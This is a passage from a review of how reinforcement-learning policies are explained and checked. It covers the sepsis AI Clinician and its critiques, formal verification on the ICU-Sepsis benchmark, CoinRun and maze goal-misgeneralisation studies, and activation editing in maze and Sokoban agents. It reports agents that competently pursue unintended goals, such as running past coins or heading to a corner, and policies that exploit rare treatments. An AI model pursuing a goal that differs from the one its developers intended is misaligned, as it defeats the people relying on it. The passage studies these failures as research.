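The result is a table that assigns one action to each cluster. It is hardly easier to interpret than a neural network, because a cluster's entry does not show which of the 48 patient variables matter to the dose. Komorowski and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used the patient variables to predict whether doctors gave each drug and whether the policy recommended it, regardless of the dose. They then ranked the variables by their importance to the forest and concluded that the policy "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters".

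Like the tree surrogate in Pong, the forest may favour the wrong one of two correlated variables. It also cannot explain why the policy recommends a large dose rather than a small one.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, call the analysis misleading. They argue that it shows only what distinguishes the policy's decisions from the doctors'. This objection seems to rest on a misreading, because the caption they quote describes predicting the policy's decisions and the doctors' decisions separately. They are right, however, that a ranking over all patients does not explain any individual dose.

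Their other objections concern the policy itself. In most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built, a policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues consider this implausible and suspect the evaluation method, weighted importance sampling, which gives patients more weight if their doctors acted as the policy recommends. At each step, the method multiplies a patient's weight by the policy's probability of the doctors' action, divided by how often doctors take that action in that state. For this calculation, Komorowski and colleagues assumed the policy chooses its recommended action 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, each has a probability of about 0.0004, so one disagreement reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Very sick patients who died despite intensive treatment therefore count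 fully against the doctors but barely affect the policy's score if it recommended different treatment.

Jeter and colleagues add that the policy therefore learns to avoid treating such patients. That claim is too strong, because Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling only to choose among 500 policies that were already trained.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the policy, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They show one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. The original policy might have acted differently because its design was different. Another objection does apply to the original. A patient's blood pressure may fall and then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors, all within one four-hour block. The summary of that block may show normal pressure together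 with vasopressors, and a policy could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

After several such reviews, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues examined their system in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) gave another reason for doubt in *ICU-Sepsis*, where they rebuilt the decision problem from the same database. When they required an action to occur at least five times, as the AI Clinician had, the best policy had a survival probability of 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. They suspect that such a policy exploits rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. Raising the minimum to 20 lowered the best survival probability to 0.88.

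### Where treatment policies stand now

*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept. A later protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, outlines an observational study in four intensive care units to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. This leaves open whether it would help patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions affect doctors' prescriptions.

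*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* trained a variant of DQN to treat sepsis and found that the policy could change significantly with the input features, the length of the time steps, the reward and even the random seed. An explanation of one such policy may therefore not apply to another trained the same way with a different seed.

The evidence for detecting sepsis is further along, though mixed. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert system across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Independent researchers found that a widely used model from the company Epic caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Both systems predict who has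 sepsis and do not choose doses.

### A network copied from a computed optimum

Choudhary and colleagues released their version with the higher threshold as ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms. It represents each cluster by its average values on 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results, severity scores and doses. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the expected return equals the probability of survival. If an agent picks an action that doctors rarely took in a cluster, the benchmark replaces it with a random choice from the actions they commonly took there.

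Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a neural network on this benchmark and examined which features the network uses. Gross's version of the benchmark has 25 actions and 717 states, including one added to represent the moment before admission. Gross describes the other 716 as patient conditions, but only 713 are clusters of patients. The other three are death and survival, which PyPI's *The ICU-Sepsis Environment* lists as states, and a final state that follows both, which Choudhary and colleagues include.

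Training had three stages:

1. A program called Storm computed a policy with the highest possible probability of survival, using the benchmark's transition probabilities.
2. A network with four layers of 512 units learned to predict that policy's action from each cluster's 47 features. This is called behavioural cloning.
3. The network continued training with PPO for 25,000 episodes. Whenever it chose an action that was not optimal, a safety mechanism called a shield replaced it with a randomly selected optimal one.

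These are the survival probabilities on the benchmark:

| Policy | Survival probability |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0.633 |
| Random actions | 0.78 |
| Doctors, estimated from the records | 0.78 |
| PPO trained from scratch by Choudhary and colleagues | 0.86 |
| Gross's network | 0.8751 |
| Best possible | 0.8751 |

Gross's network matches the best possible policy, but it had the computed policy's answers from the start, and the shield kept its mistakes from taking effect. The score therefore shows that the network copied the computed policy well, but it is weak evidence that the network could find good treatments by itself.

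### Checking a policy against a model

Storm is a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a system has some property. In a small example from Gross, treatment A cures a patient with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves them to a second state, where they survive with probability 0.8. The patient's overall chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B kills the patient with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves them to the same second state, so their chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The survival probability is therefore 0.86 under the best possible policy and 0.32 under the worst.

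Gross's tool, COOL-MC, connects Storm to a neural network. As *COOL-MC* (2022) explains, the tool calls the network for an action in each state while Storm builds the model. It then keeps only the transitions that follow from that action. In the sepsis benchmark, this reduces 112,821 transitions to 35,045. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choice of actions.

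A formal language called PCTL can then express questions about whole courses of treatment. The operator ◇ means "eventually", so P(◇ survived) is the probability that a patient eventually reaches survival. The operator U means "until", so P(no treatment U survived) is the probability that a patient reaches survival without the policy giving any drugs before then.

Storm identifies states only by number, so COOL-MC labels them by their features. One label marks states whose SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter of values. Under any policy, at least 44.28% of patients are in such a state at some point. This figure includes patients who were already in one on admission, although Gross calls the organ failure "unavoidable".

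These answers are exact for the model. They are still only as accurate as its transition probabilities, which Choudhary and colleagues estimated from records.

### Feature pruning and permutation importance

Gross used two methods to find out which features the network uses. One, feature pruning, sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero, which is equivalent to always giving the network a zero for that feature. COOL-MC then rebuilds the Markov chain and recalculates the probability of survival. The feature's importance is the drop in that probability.

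Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the states without changing the weights. For example, a cluster might receive another cluster's blood pressure but keep its own values for everything else. The more often shuffling a feature changes the action in a state, the more important the feature is in that state.

Suppose a much simpler policy uses only the previous fluid dose d and the blood pressure b, both scaled so that zero is the average. It gives fluids if 2d − b is positive. There are four clusters:

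| Cluster | d | b | 2d − b | Action | Action with d pruned | Action with b pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | fluids | fluids | fluids |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fluids | none | fluids |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none | fluids | none |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −3 | none | none | none |

Pruning the dose changes the action in clusters 2 and 3, while pruning the blood pressure doesn't change the action in any cluster. If each cluster contains a quarter of the patients and a wrong action lowers survival from 0.9 to 0.8, pruning the dose lowers overall survival from 0.9 to 0.85.

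To compute permutation importance for cluster 1, we replace its dose with each of the four values in the table. Two of them are −1, which gives 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, so the policy no longer gives fluids. The action changes half the time, as it does in the other clusters. Replacing the blood pressure with each of its four values never changes the action. The previous dose therefore ranks first in 100% of clusters.

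Suppose the policy uses 1.1d − b instead. It gives the two features almost equal weight, but every action in the table and both importance scores stay the same. A ranking based on changed actions can therefore make a feature look dominant when its weight is only slightly larger.

### What the rankings show about courses of treatment

In Gross's results, pruning the feature input_4hourly caused the largest drop in survival, and permutation importance ranked it first in 93.4% of states. Gross describes this feature as the total fluid dose in the preceding four hours. The size of the drop appears only in a bar chart. Survival is not a very sensitive measure here, since even a policy that acts at random scores less than 0.1 below the best possible one.

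Gross then labelled each state where this feature ranked first and asked how likely a patient is to reach one. This and other PCTL queries gave the following results for the trained network:

| Course of treatment | Probability |
|---|---|
| The patient survives without ever receiving treatment | 0.2159 |
| The patient receives maximum fluids without vasopressors at some point | 0.5414 |
| The patient receives the maximum dose of both at some point | 0.1029 |
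| The patient reaches a state where input_4hourly ranks first | 1.0 |

The first three probabilities describe behaviour that the policy's overall score cannot show. The last adds little to the figure of 93.4%. Treatment under the best policy lasts about 11 steps on average. If the feature ranked first in only half the states and each step were an independent draw, a patient would still reach at least one such state with probability 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 0.9995.

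A more informative query would use "until" to find the probability that the feature ranks first at every step before survival or death. Under the same rough assumption, the actual figure of 93.4% would give 0.934¹¹, or about 0.47. The true value could be higher or lower because patients tend to move between similar states.

### Whether the policy merely continues earlier dosing

Gross first suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose rather than respond to the patient's condition, and later presents this as a finding. Both methods change the network's inputs, so they give good evidence that the policy relies on input_4hourly. But they do not show whether a higher value leads to a higher or lower dose. A policy that stopped giving fluids after every large dose could produce the same rankings.

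Gross also warns that such a policy could fail if dosing history and clinical condition were no longer related as they are in the benchmark. The concern is reasonable, but Gross did not test the network on data where that relationship had changed. The paper does not discuss the following alternative explanations and problems.

One problem is that the network receives the average feature values of the patient's current cluster, so the previous-dose feature does not record the dose this policy just gave. If the policy gives the maximum dose and the patient moves to a cluster where the average dose is low, the network receives a low value. The policy therefore cannot simply repeat its own last dose, as an agent could if its past actions were among its inputs.

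The feature may not describe the previous dose. Jeter and colleagues describe the AI Clinician's states and actions as summaries of the same four-hour block, and ICU-Sepsis largely follows the AI Clinician's procedure. If input_4hourly also summarizes that block, it gives the average fluid dose that doctors chose in the same block for which the policy must choose a dose. In a cluster where almost nobody received fluids, only actions without fluids would be common enough to pass the threshold of 20. The best policy would then have little choice but to give no fluids, and input_4hourly would predict its fluid dose almost perfectly. The network's reliance on the feature would come from how the benchmark defines actions, regardless of what the patients needed.

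Another possibility is that the network uses the feature to recognise clusters. Storm computed the best action for each cluster number without using any clinical features, and the network then had to match 713 fixed lists of features to those actions. It has about 820,000 weights, or more than 1,000 for each cluster, so it could memorise many of the matches. Few clusters are likely to have the same average fluid dose, which has many decimal places, unless nobody in them received fluids. A network that used this dose to identify clusters would depend on it heavily without following any rule about continuing treatment.

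The comparison between the previous dose and the patient's condition is also uneven, because information about organ function is spread over many features, and one of these, the SOFA score, is calculated from several of the others. If one feature changes, the rest still show how sick the patient is. Each may therefore look unimportant even if the policy depends on them as a group, as with the either-sensor heater.

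The effect of pruning also depends on what zero means, because the network still receives a value of zero rather than no information about the dose. The benchmark provides normalised averages, in which zero is roughly a typical value, but Gross does not state whether the network received these or the original units. If it received normalised values, pruning input_4hourly sets every patient's dose to a roughly typical one. If it received millilitres, pruning sets every patient's dose to no fluid.

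Scale may also have affected what the network learned. In original units, fluid doses vary by hundreds of millilitres, while blood pH varies by a fraction of a unit, so the dose would have a much larger influence on the first layer early in training. But scale alone would not explain why the fluid dose ranked first, because a patient's total fluid balance can vary even more.

Relying on the previous dose is not necessarily a weakness. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally given fluids until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, before starting vasopressors. Following that rule requires knowing how much fluid the patient has already received. Treatment history can also carry information about the patient. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) found that combining it with sequences of clinical data improved predictive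 models, although predicting what happens to patients is a different task from choosing their treatment.

### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would be to vary input_4hourly across its normal range in each cluster, keep the other 46 features fixed, and record the fluid dose the network chooses. If the network continues earlier dosing, the dose should rise fairly steadily with the feature in most clusters. If it uses the feature as a label, small changes in the feature should make the dose jump up and down.

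To compare how much the policy depends on dosing history and on the patient's condition, one could shuffle all the clinical measurements as a group, then do the same with all the dosing features. Shuffling the measurements together keeps them consistent with each other but not with the doses. If this changed few actions, Gross's conclusion would be much stronger. If it changed many, the claim that the policy largely ignores the patient's condition would be wrong, even though input_4hourly ranks first among individual features.

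A test of generalisation could replace the fluid values with values from a hospital with different dosing habits, while leaving the transition probabilities unchanged. Since the transitions depend only on the cluster and the action, the best possible survival probability would still be 0.8751. Any drop in survival under the network's policy would therefore come from its reliance on the altered feature. Learned sepsis policies can vary with the random seed, so it would be best to repeat all three tests on several networks, including some trained without cloning.

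Even clear results would describe policies for this benchmark rather than good treatment for sepsis. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions that guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. Abruptly changing a vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and the benchmark does not account for this, among other things. A policy can therefore get the best possible score while recommending sudden changes that doctors would avoid.

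## CoinRun and a maze: goals that training could not tell apart

In a video game, unlike in a hospital, researchers can build new situations and watch what an agent does in them. They can separate two things that always occurred together in training, such as a coin and the right-hand end of the level in the game CoinRun, or a piece of cheese and the top right corner in a later maze experiment.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. A program generates each level at random. The agent starts on the far left, and the coin lies on the far right, behind enemies and other obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

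### Finding and naming features in a hidden layer

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CoinRun with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 image and outputs action probabilities and a state value. Two small squares in the image show the agent's velocity. Since only the coin gives a reward, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200.

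They looked for objects in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to one another. In a convolutional layer, the activations form channels. Each channel is a grid that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. The third of the five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, was the easiest to interpret. They found and named its features in three steps:

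1. They sampled a few thousand frames of play and calculated how much each activation contributed to the value.
2. They compressed these contributions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that replaces many channels with a few weighted combinations. Most of the combinations turned out to be close to single channels.
3. For each combination, they collected the image patches that activated it most strongly and chose a name by looking at them.

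The names, which included "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "enemy moving left", describe only the strongest examples. In a related analysis, a feature that responded to coins also responded to the velocity square when the agent was moving right at full speed.

For the first step, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients. If A(x) is the list of activations for image x, and F turns activations into the value, the contributions are

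A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual size. Suppose the value is c + w, capped at 1, where c is a coin feature and w is a wall feature, and both are 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either leaves the value at 1, and the ordinary gradient is zero for both. Integrated gradients also covers the first half of the path, where the value is still rising, and gives each feature a contribution of 0.5. The contributions always add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), which is 1 here.

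The same calculation works for an action probability, but Hilton and colleagues mostly explained the value. They called positive contributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". Coins were usually good news and enemies bad news.

### Misjudged objects and blinded agents

To find errors, the researchers searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such step, the network's value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions. Some real failures had a different cause, such as one in which an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory,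 so the agent drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

These explanations could be plausible but wrong, so Hilton and colleagues tested two of the features by editing the network. A feature's direction v is its list of 32 channel weights, and the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes everything along v and keeps the rest. They built P into the weights of the next layer, which amounts to disconnecting roughly one channel. Each network then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

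| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the names. In the third row, collisions with enemies moving right also rose, probably because enemies can turn around. The edits changed how the agent played, so they are evidence about the policy, unlike the contributions to the value.

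The last row shows that the edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Hiding the buzzsaws completely raised failures by about 32 percentage points, but the edit raised them by only 12. Repeating the edit could not make the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for coins.

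### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

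This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent outside training competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle also relied on a coincidence, but they could no longer play when it ended.

A moved coin often lies on the agent's route anyway, so the share of coins the agent collects is misleading by itself. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin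 somewhat less often than this calculation predicted, so it could have been weakly attracted to coins.

They also ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published on levels with moved coins, and it ran past them too. (The images in this test lacked the velocity squares, so they were unfamiliar in another way as well.)

"Reach the end" could still mean two things. The agent might head for the tall wall that closes every level, or it might simply move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Three rules that lead to the same behaviour in training then predict different behaviour:

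| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin moved off the route | Permeable wall, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | reaches the end | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | reaches the end | passes the coin | stays at the wall |
| Move right | reaches the end | passes the coin | passes through the wall |

The agent passed through the permeable wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, but its value estimate was highest just before the wall. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the value estimate was much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. So the value estimate had come to depend on the wall, while the policy moved right regardless of it.

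The agents ran past moved coins far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level.

### Could attribution have revealed this?

On the original levels, coins made a positive contribution to the value. This may not mean that the agent's goal is to reach coins because, as Hilton and colleagues noted, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its predictions would be the same. The size of the coin's contribution is therefore a poor guide to what the network will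 do when the coin appears without the wall.

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for their own agent, and these highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. That might have raised suspicion, but someone who trusted the maps would have concluded that the agent seeks the wall, which is also wrong. The maps explained the agent's value function, which had learned something different from its policy.

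A feature that responds to coins shows only that coins affect some activations inside the network. Later layers might use the feature to choose a route, estimate how much of the level remains, or time a jump, or they might not use it. Even showing that the feature affects the agent's actions would not show that the agent seeks coins, because an agent that jumps whenever it sees a coin relies on the coin without seeking it. An agent seeks coins if its actions bring it closer to them from many different positions, and the original levels can't test this because they contain only one arrangement of coin and exit.

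Hilton and colleagues could have run a better test on the original levels than any that was reported, by applying their edit to the coin feature. If the blinded agent had still finished nearly every level, that would have been evidence that it did not need to see the coin. The evidence would have been incomplete, because the network might have detected coins in other ways, as it did buzzsaws.

A policy is easier to check when people can read it. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a decision tree learned to cross a small grid where the lava never moved and the goal was always in the top right corner. Reading the tree was enough to see that it had not learned to look for the goal. Tests with the goal and lava moved confirmed this, and training on varied grids fixed it. The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but Langosco and colleagues would count it as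 a capability failure because the agent got stuck in the new grids.

Both failures lower the score, so they are easy to confuse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well an agent does at the suspected unintended goal. A low score on the real task and a high score on the unintended goal suggest that the agent is still competent.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test, which compares how probable the agent's path is under policies that pursue some goal and under policies that react only to the square in front of them. In a 20 × 20 grid, paths to the old goal had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal-pursuing policies and 30 under the reactive ones, where lower means more probable. For a policy that no longer navigated competently, the figures were 72 and 69. The test classified both correctly, but the researchers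 had generated the paths with a script, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Which of several goals an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a different maze to reach objects such as a red cross, and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Neither preference is general, and both would be hard to guess from the reward.

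Brown and Young tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to pursue either one object or two in succession, then tested each agent in mazes on 276 pairs of objects. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the other pairs.

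An agent trained on a second object often kept a preference for the shape or colour of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. This matters to anyone who examines a policy using only levels from its last stage of training. Brown and Young also present a model with a few variables that predicts these preferences from the training history, but they tested it only in these deliberately simple mazes.

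### Cheese or corner

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. The researchers wanted to know whether the maze determined where the agent went.

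They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Each of these mazes has a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the agent reaches the cheese as σ(b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …), where each z is a property of the maze. Of eleven properties, six predicted better than the baseline by themselves. Many were strongly correlated, so Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign:

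| Property | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three, accuracy was 82.4%. The negative signs mean the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

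They also conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close, even if the walls make the route long. The evidence for this is weaker. Dropping the last property lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its coefficient was zero in three and positive in one, although these regressions used only about 550 mazes each. Testing the effect of visual distance directly would require changing it while keeping the other distances fixed.

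### Editing the cheese channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. To test whether the policy uses these channels, they copied the channels' activations from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the channels encode only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

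Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

A second comparison, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, was less clear. Copying the 11 channels changed action probabilities by 1.26% when the location of the cheese was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Copying 11 other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are weaker than one would expect if the original 11 channels recorded only the location of the cheese.

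Next, they edited the channels by hand. They set just one of the 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they took the direct path from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the actions along it:

(π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

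In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are per-step averages, not success rates. On a ten-step path, a mean of 0.647 gives about a 1% chance (0.647¹⁰) of following the whole path without a detour, and 0.695 gives about 3%. The agent may still reach the target after a detour, but the measure does not count that.

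The edits worked best near the route from the start to the top right corner, and less well farther from it and in larger mazes. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find. Hilton and colleagues had the same difficulty with buzzsaws.

They also tried a broader edit. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

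Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but their results for the cheese vector fit the more modest claim that the channels encode where the cheese is. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, because the network already encoded the cheese's location. The edits show that the policy uses this information to choose its actions, but not what makes it head for the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

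### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent's network may represent the route to a goal as well as the goal itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such routes in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

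The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a model for predicting the effects of its actions. Its network has three recurrent layers, which keep activations from one step to the next, and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board.

Bush and colleagues tested for two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five values: up, down, left, right and never. To detect a concept, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each value k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding activation in the square's list g, adds up the products to get wₖ · g, and picks the value with the highest total.

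The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, which formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions improved during the wait.

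These results still show only a correlation, this time between activations and later moves. A probe can succeed because the activations contain information that the rest of the network ignores. For example, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes predicted which animal a language model would name in its next sentence, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) near 0.6 for two of the models. But changing what the probes had found did not appear to change the animal, and the paper concludes that planning is unlikely in this case.

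Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations too. To make a square represent value k, they replaced g with g + wₖ. This raises the probe's total for k by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive. The total rises whether or not the network uses the information, so the test is whether the agent's moves change.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of these edits that succeeded and, for comparison, the percentage for similar edits using random vectors.

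| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edit marked only the first step of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. The agent therefore does use these activations to choose its moves. Success was fairly easy in these levels, though, because an agent that avoided the short route had one obvious alternative. This may be why random vectors often succeeded too, with results that varied widely between sets.

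In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a harder test on a similar network. They recorded 10,000 moves in ordinary levels and tried to make the agent take a different action each time. Edits based on probes for box movements succeeded in 82.5% of cases, but edits based on probes for the agent's own movements succeeded in only 20.7%. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), trained its probes for the agent's and boxes' directions on hard levels that require long-term plans.

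Taufeeque and colleagues found that they did not need probes, because many individual channels already represent movement in one direction. A high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. Editing these channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the agent. The lower figure is partly due to the test, because the agent channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

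They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying such paths. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 unlabelled channels. The 10.5% drop shows that the unlabelled channels also store some useful information.

Some of the weights between these channels extend a route by one square forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. At an obstacle, negative activations spread back along the route and erase its last few squares, so that another route can replace it. The same patterns appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists several of the Sokoban findings, including searching from both ends and revising bad plans,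 as criteria in a study of AI agents that do research.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used this account to predict that multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 would keep longer routes stable. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. With this change, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

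## Ms. Pac-Man: whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal

Researchers found out what the CoinRun and maze agents were pursuing by moving objects and editing the agents' networks. Most people who receive an explanation of an agent can do neither, so they have to work out its goal from the explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025; XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning) tested how well people do this in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating one of four energy pills briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them too.

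### Four goals and four kinds of explanation

Towers and colleagues trained one DQN agent for each of four rewards:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for each time step.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step, so the best policy is to die quickly.

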